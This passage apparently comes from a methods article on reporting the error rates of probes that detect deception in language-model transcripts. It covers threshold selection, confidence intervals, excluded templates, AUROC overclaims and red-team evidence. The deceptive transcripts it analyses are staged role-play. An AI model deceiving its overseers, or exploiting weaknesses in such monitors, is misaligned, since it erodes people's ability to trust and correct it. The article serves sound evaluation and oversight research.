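| Source of the threshold | Sixth-highest score among 100 other honest transcripts, fixed before the test | A threshold chosen on the test data makes error rates look too low |
| Interval method | FNR 0.5% to 24.7% (Wilson, assuming a correlation of 0.5 within templates); FPR 7.0% to 19.8% (Wilson) | With two misses, the limits depend on the method |
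| Detectors tried | 32 probes, one per layer; the researchers chose one on separate data | The best of many useless probes can look good by chance |
| Exclusions | One of 11 deceptive templates, dropped before scoring because reviewers judged its 5 transcripts to be fiction | Removing difficult cases can lower the FNR |
| Labels | Two reviewers who didn't see the probe's scores | Two wrong labels could matter as much as both misses |
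| Population sampled | Role-play scenarios that the researchers wrote for one language model | The intervals apply only to transcripts of this kind |

Several entries change how a reader would interpret the results. The threshold flagged 5 of the 100 calibration transcripts but 12 of the 100 honest test transcripts. If both sets came from the same source, 12 or more false alarms would occur in about 6% of experiments. That could be chance, but a reader would want to know whether the two sets differed.

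If the reviewers were wrong about the excluded template and the probe would have missed all five of its transcripts, the FNR would be 7 in 55, or 12.7%. The researchers should therefore keep the excluded transcripts and report the probe's results on them separately.

The AUROC's logit interval of 0.923 to 0.995 is also too narrow, because it treats transcripts from the same template as independent. Suppose the two missed transcripts account for all the wrongly ranked pairs, and the correlation within templates is again 0.5. Multiplying the deceptive transcripts' part of the variance by the design effect of 3 gives an interval of about 0.81 to 0.998. Like the FNR interval, this one depends on an assumed correlation, which the report should state.

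Researchers can support most of the report by releasing one file of 150 rows, with each transcript's score, label and template. Readers could then recalculate the error rates, redraw the ROC curve and try other assumptions about dependence. The draft NIST guidance recommends considering this kind of item-level release.

Some evaluators have good reasons to withhold their data. ISED warns that published jailbreaks can help attackers, and that test questions can end up in later models' training data. It suggests sharing sensitive details only with trusted organisations or the developer. These risks rarely justify withholding the minimum report, because counts, scores and template numbers don't reveal the prompts.

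### Wording the claim

The minimum report supports a fairly limited claim. An overclaim based on the same data is easy to write, and much easier to remember.

| Supported claim | Overclaim |
|---|---|
| "In role-play scenarios written for this study, the probe missed 2 of 50 deceptive transcripts (FNR 4%; 95% interval 0.5% to 25%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 within templates). Its FPR was 12% (7% to 20%)." | "Our probe detects 96% of AI deception with 98% accuracy." |

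The 98% in the overclaim is the probe's AUROC, not its accuracy, which was 91%. The 96% is the observed TPR, but the interval extends down to 75%. The phrase "AI deception" extends the result from staged role-play to every kind of deception by every model. The sentence also leaves out false alarms, which would make up about 12 in every 13 alarms if 1% of transcripts were deceptive.

A paper can report its uncertainty correctly and still overstate its conclusion. Ma, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, tested an image classifier on 50 patients, 12 of whom had malignant tumours. The classifier found 11 of the 12, a sensitivity of 91.7%. In the abstract, they give the 95% interval, 61.5% to 99.8%, and acknowledge that the small test leaves substantial uncertainty, but they conclude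 that the model "shows promise for clinical deployment". The interval includes sensitivities at which the classifier would miss more than a third of malignant tumours. It would have been more accurate to conclude that the model was worth testing on more patients.

Researchers can often work out the strongest possible claim before they run a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from a language model. The calculation compares how likely a result is under two possible harm rates. If a test of 520 prompts finds no harmful output, the result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But if the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one, which is almost no evidence. The calculation assumes that the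 prompts are independent.

The same method works for a detector. If the hypothetical probe's 50 deceptive transcripts were independent, 2 misses would be just over three times as likely with an FNR of 5% as with one of 10%. This is evidence for the lower rate, but it is too weak to rule out the higher one.

Kaur also explains why an attack's success rate is weak evidence on its own. If a set of attacks succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models, the success rate doesn't distinguish them. A TPR without an FPR is weak evidence for the same reason. The probe that caught every lie, for example, must also have flagged at least 45% of the honest answers. A claim about a detector should therefore give both rates in the same sentence, at the same threshold.

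### Objections to a fixed list

Some critics of checklists fear that people will tick the boxes without thinking. This has happened in medicine with QUADAS-2, a tool reviewers use to judge the risk of bias in diagnostic studies. One of its questions is whether the researchers set the threshold in advance, and Arredondo Montero found that reviewers often answer yes just because the paper states a threshold. ISED raises the related concern that overly rigid reporting rules encourage people to game them.

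A checklist is harder to complete without thinking if it requires specific facts instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, researchers could have to list the transcripts they used to set the threshold, which others can check, instead of just confirming that they set it properly. Researchers can still lie or forget a failed probe, but a dated plan or a public file of scores would make both harder. Filling in the checklist takes time, but most of the minimum report is already in the researchers' code and notes.

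Strict rules could also discourage exploratory work. A researcher with an idea for a new kind of probe may have only ten deceptive transcripts and no calibration split, and may try dozens of settings in an afternoon. New detectors begin with such work, and a journal that refused to publish it would lose useful ideas. The minimum report avoids this problem because it requires researchers to say what they did, without setting a minimum sample size or requiring a significant result. An exploratory paper could write "we tried about 40 settings and chose the threshold on the test data" and make no claim about the error rate on new transcripts. Gao did something similar by labelling one retrained monitor exploratory and one test set too small, but still publishing the results of both.

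For the same reason, a fixed minimum sample size is a poor rule for reporting. The evalstats package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, because Arawjo wanted a cutoff below which the software makes no guarantees. This default is sensible for a program that also runs significance tests and corrects for biased judges. But the Clopper–Pearson interval for a single error rate is valid at any sample size if the examples are independent. The interval for the 12 malignant tumours was very wide, but it was still more informative than reporting no interval.
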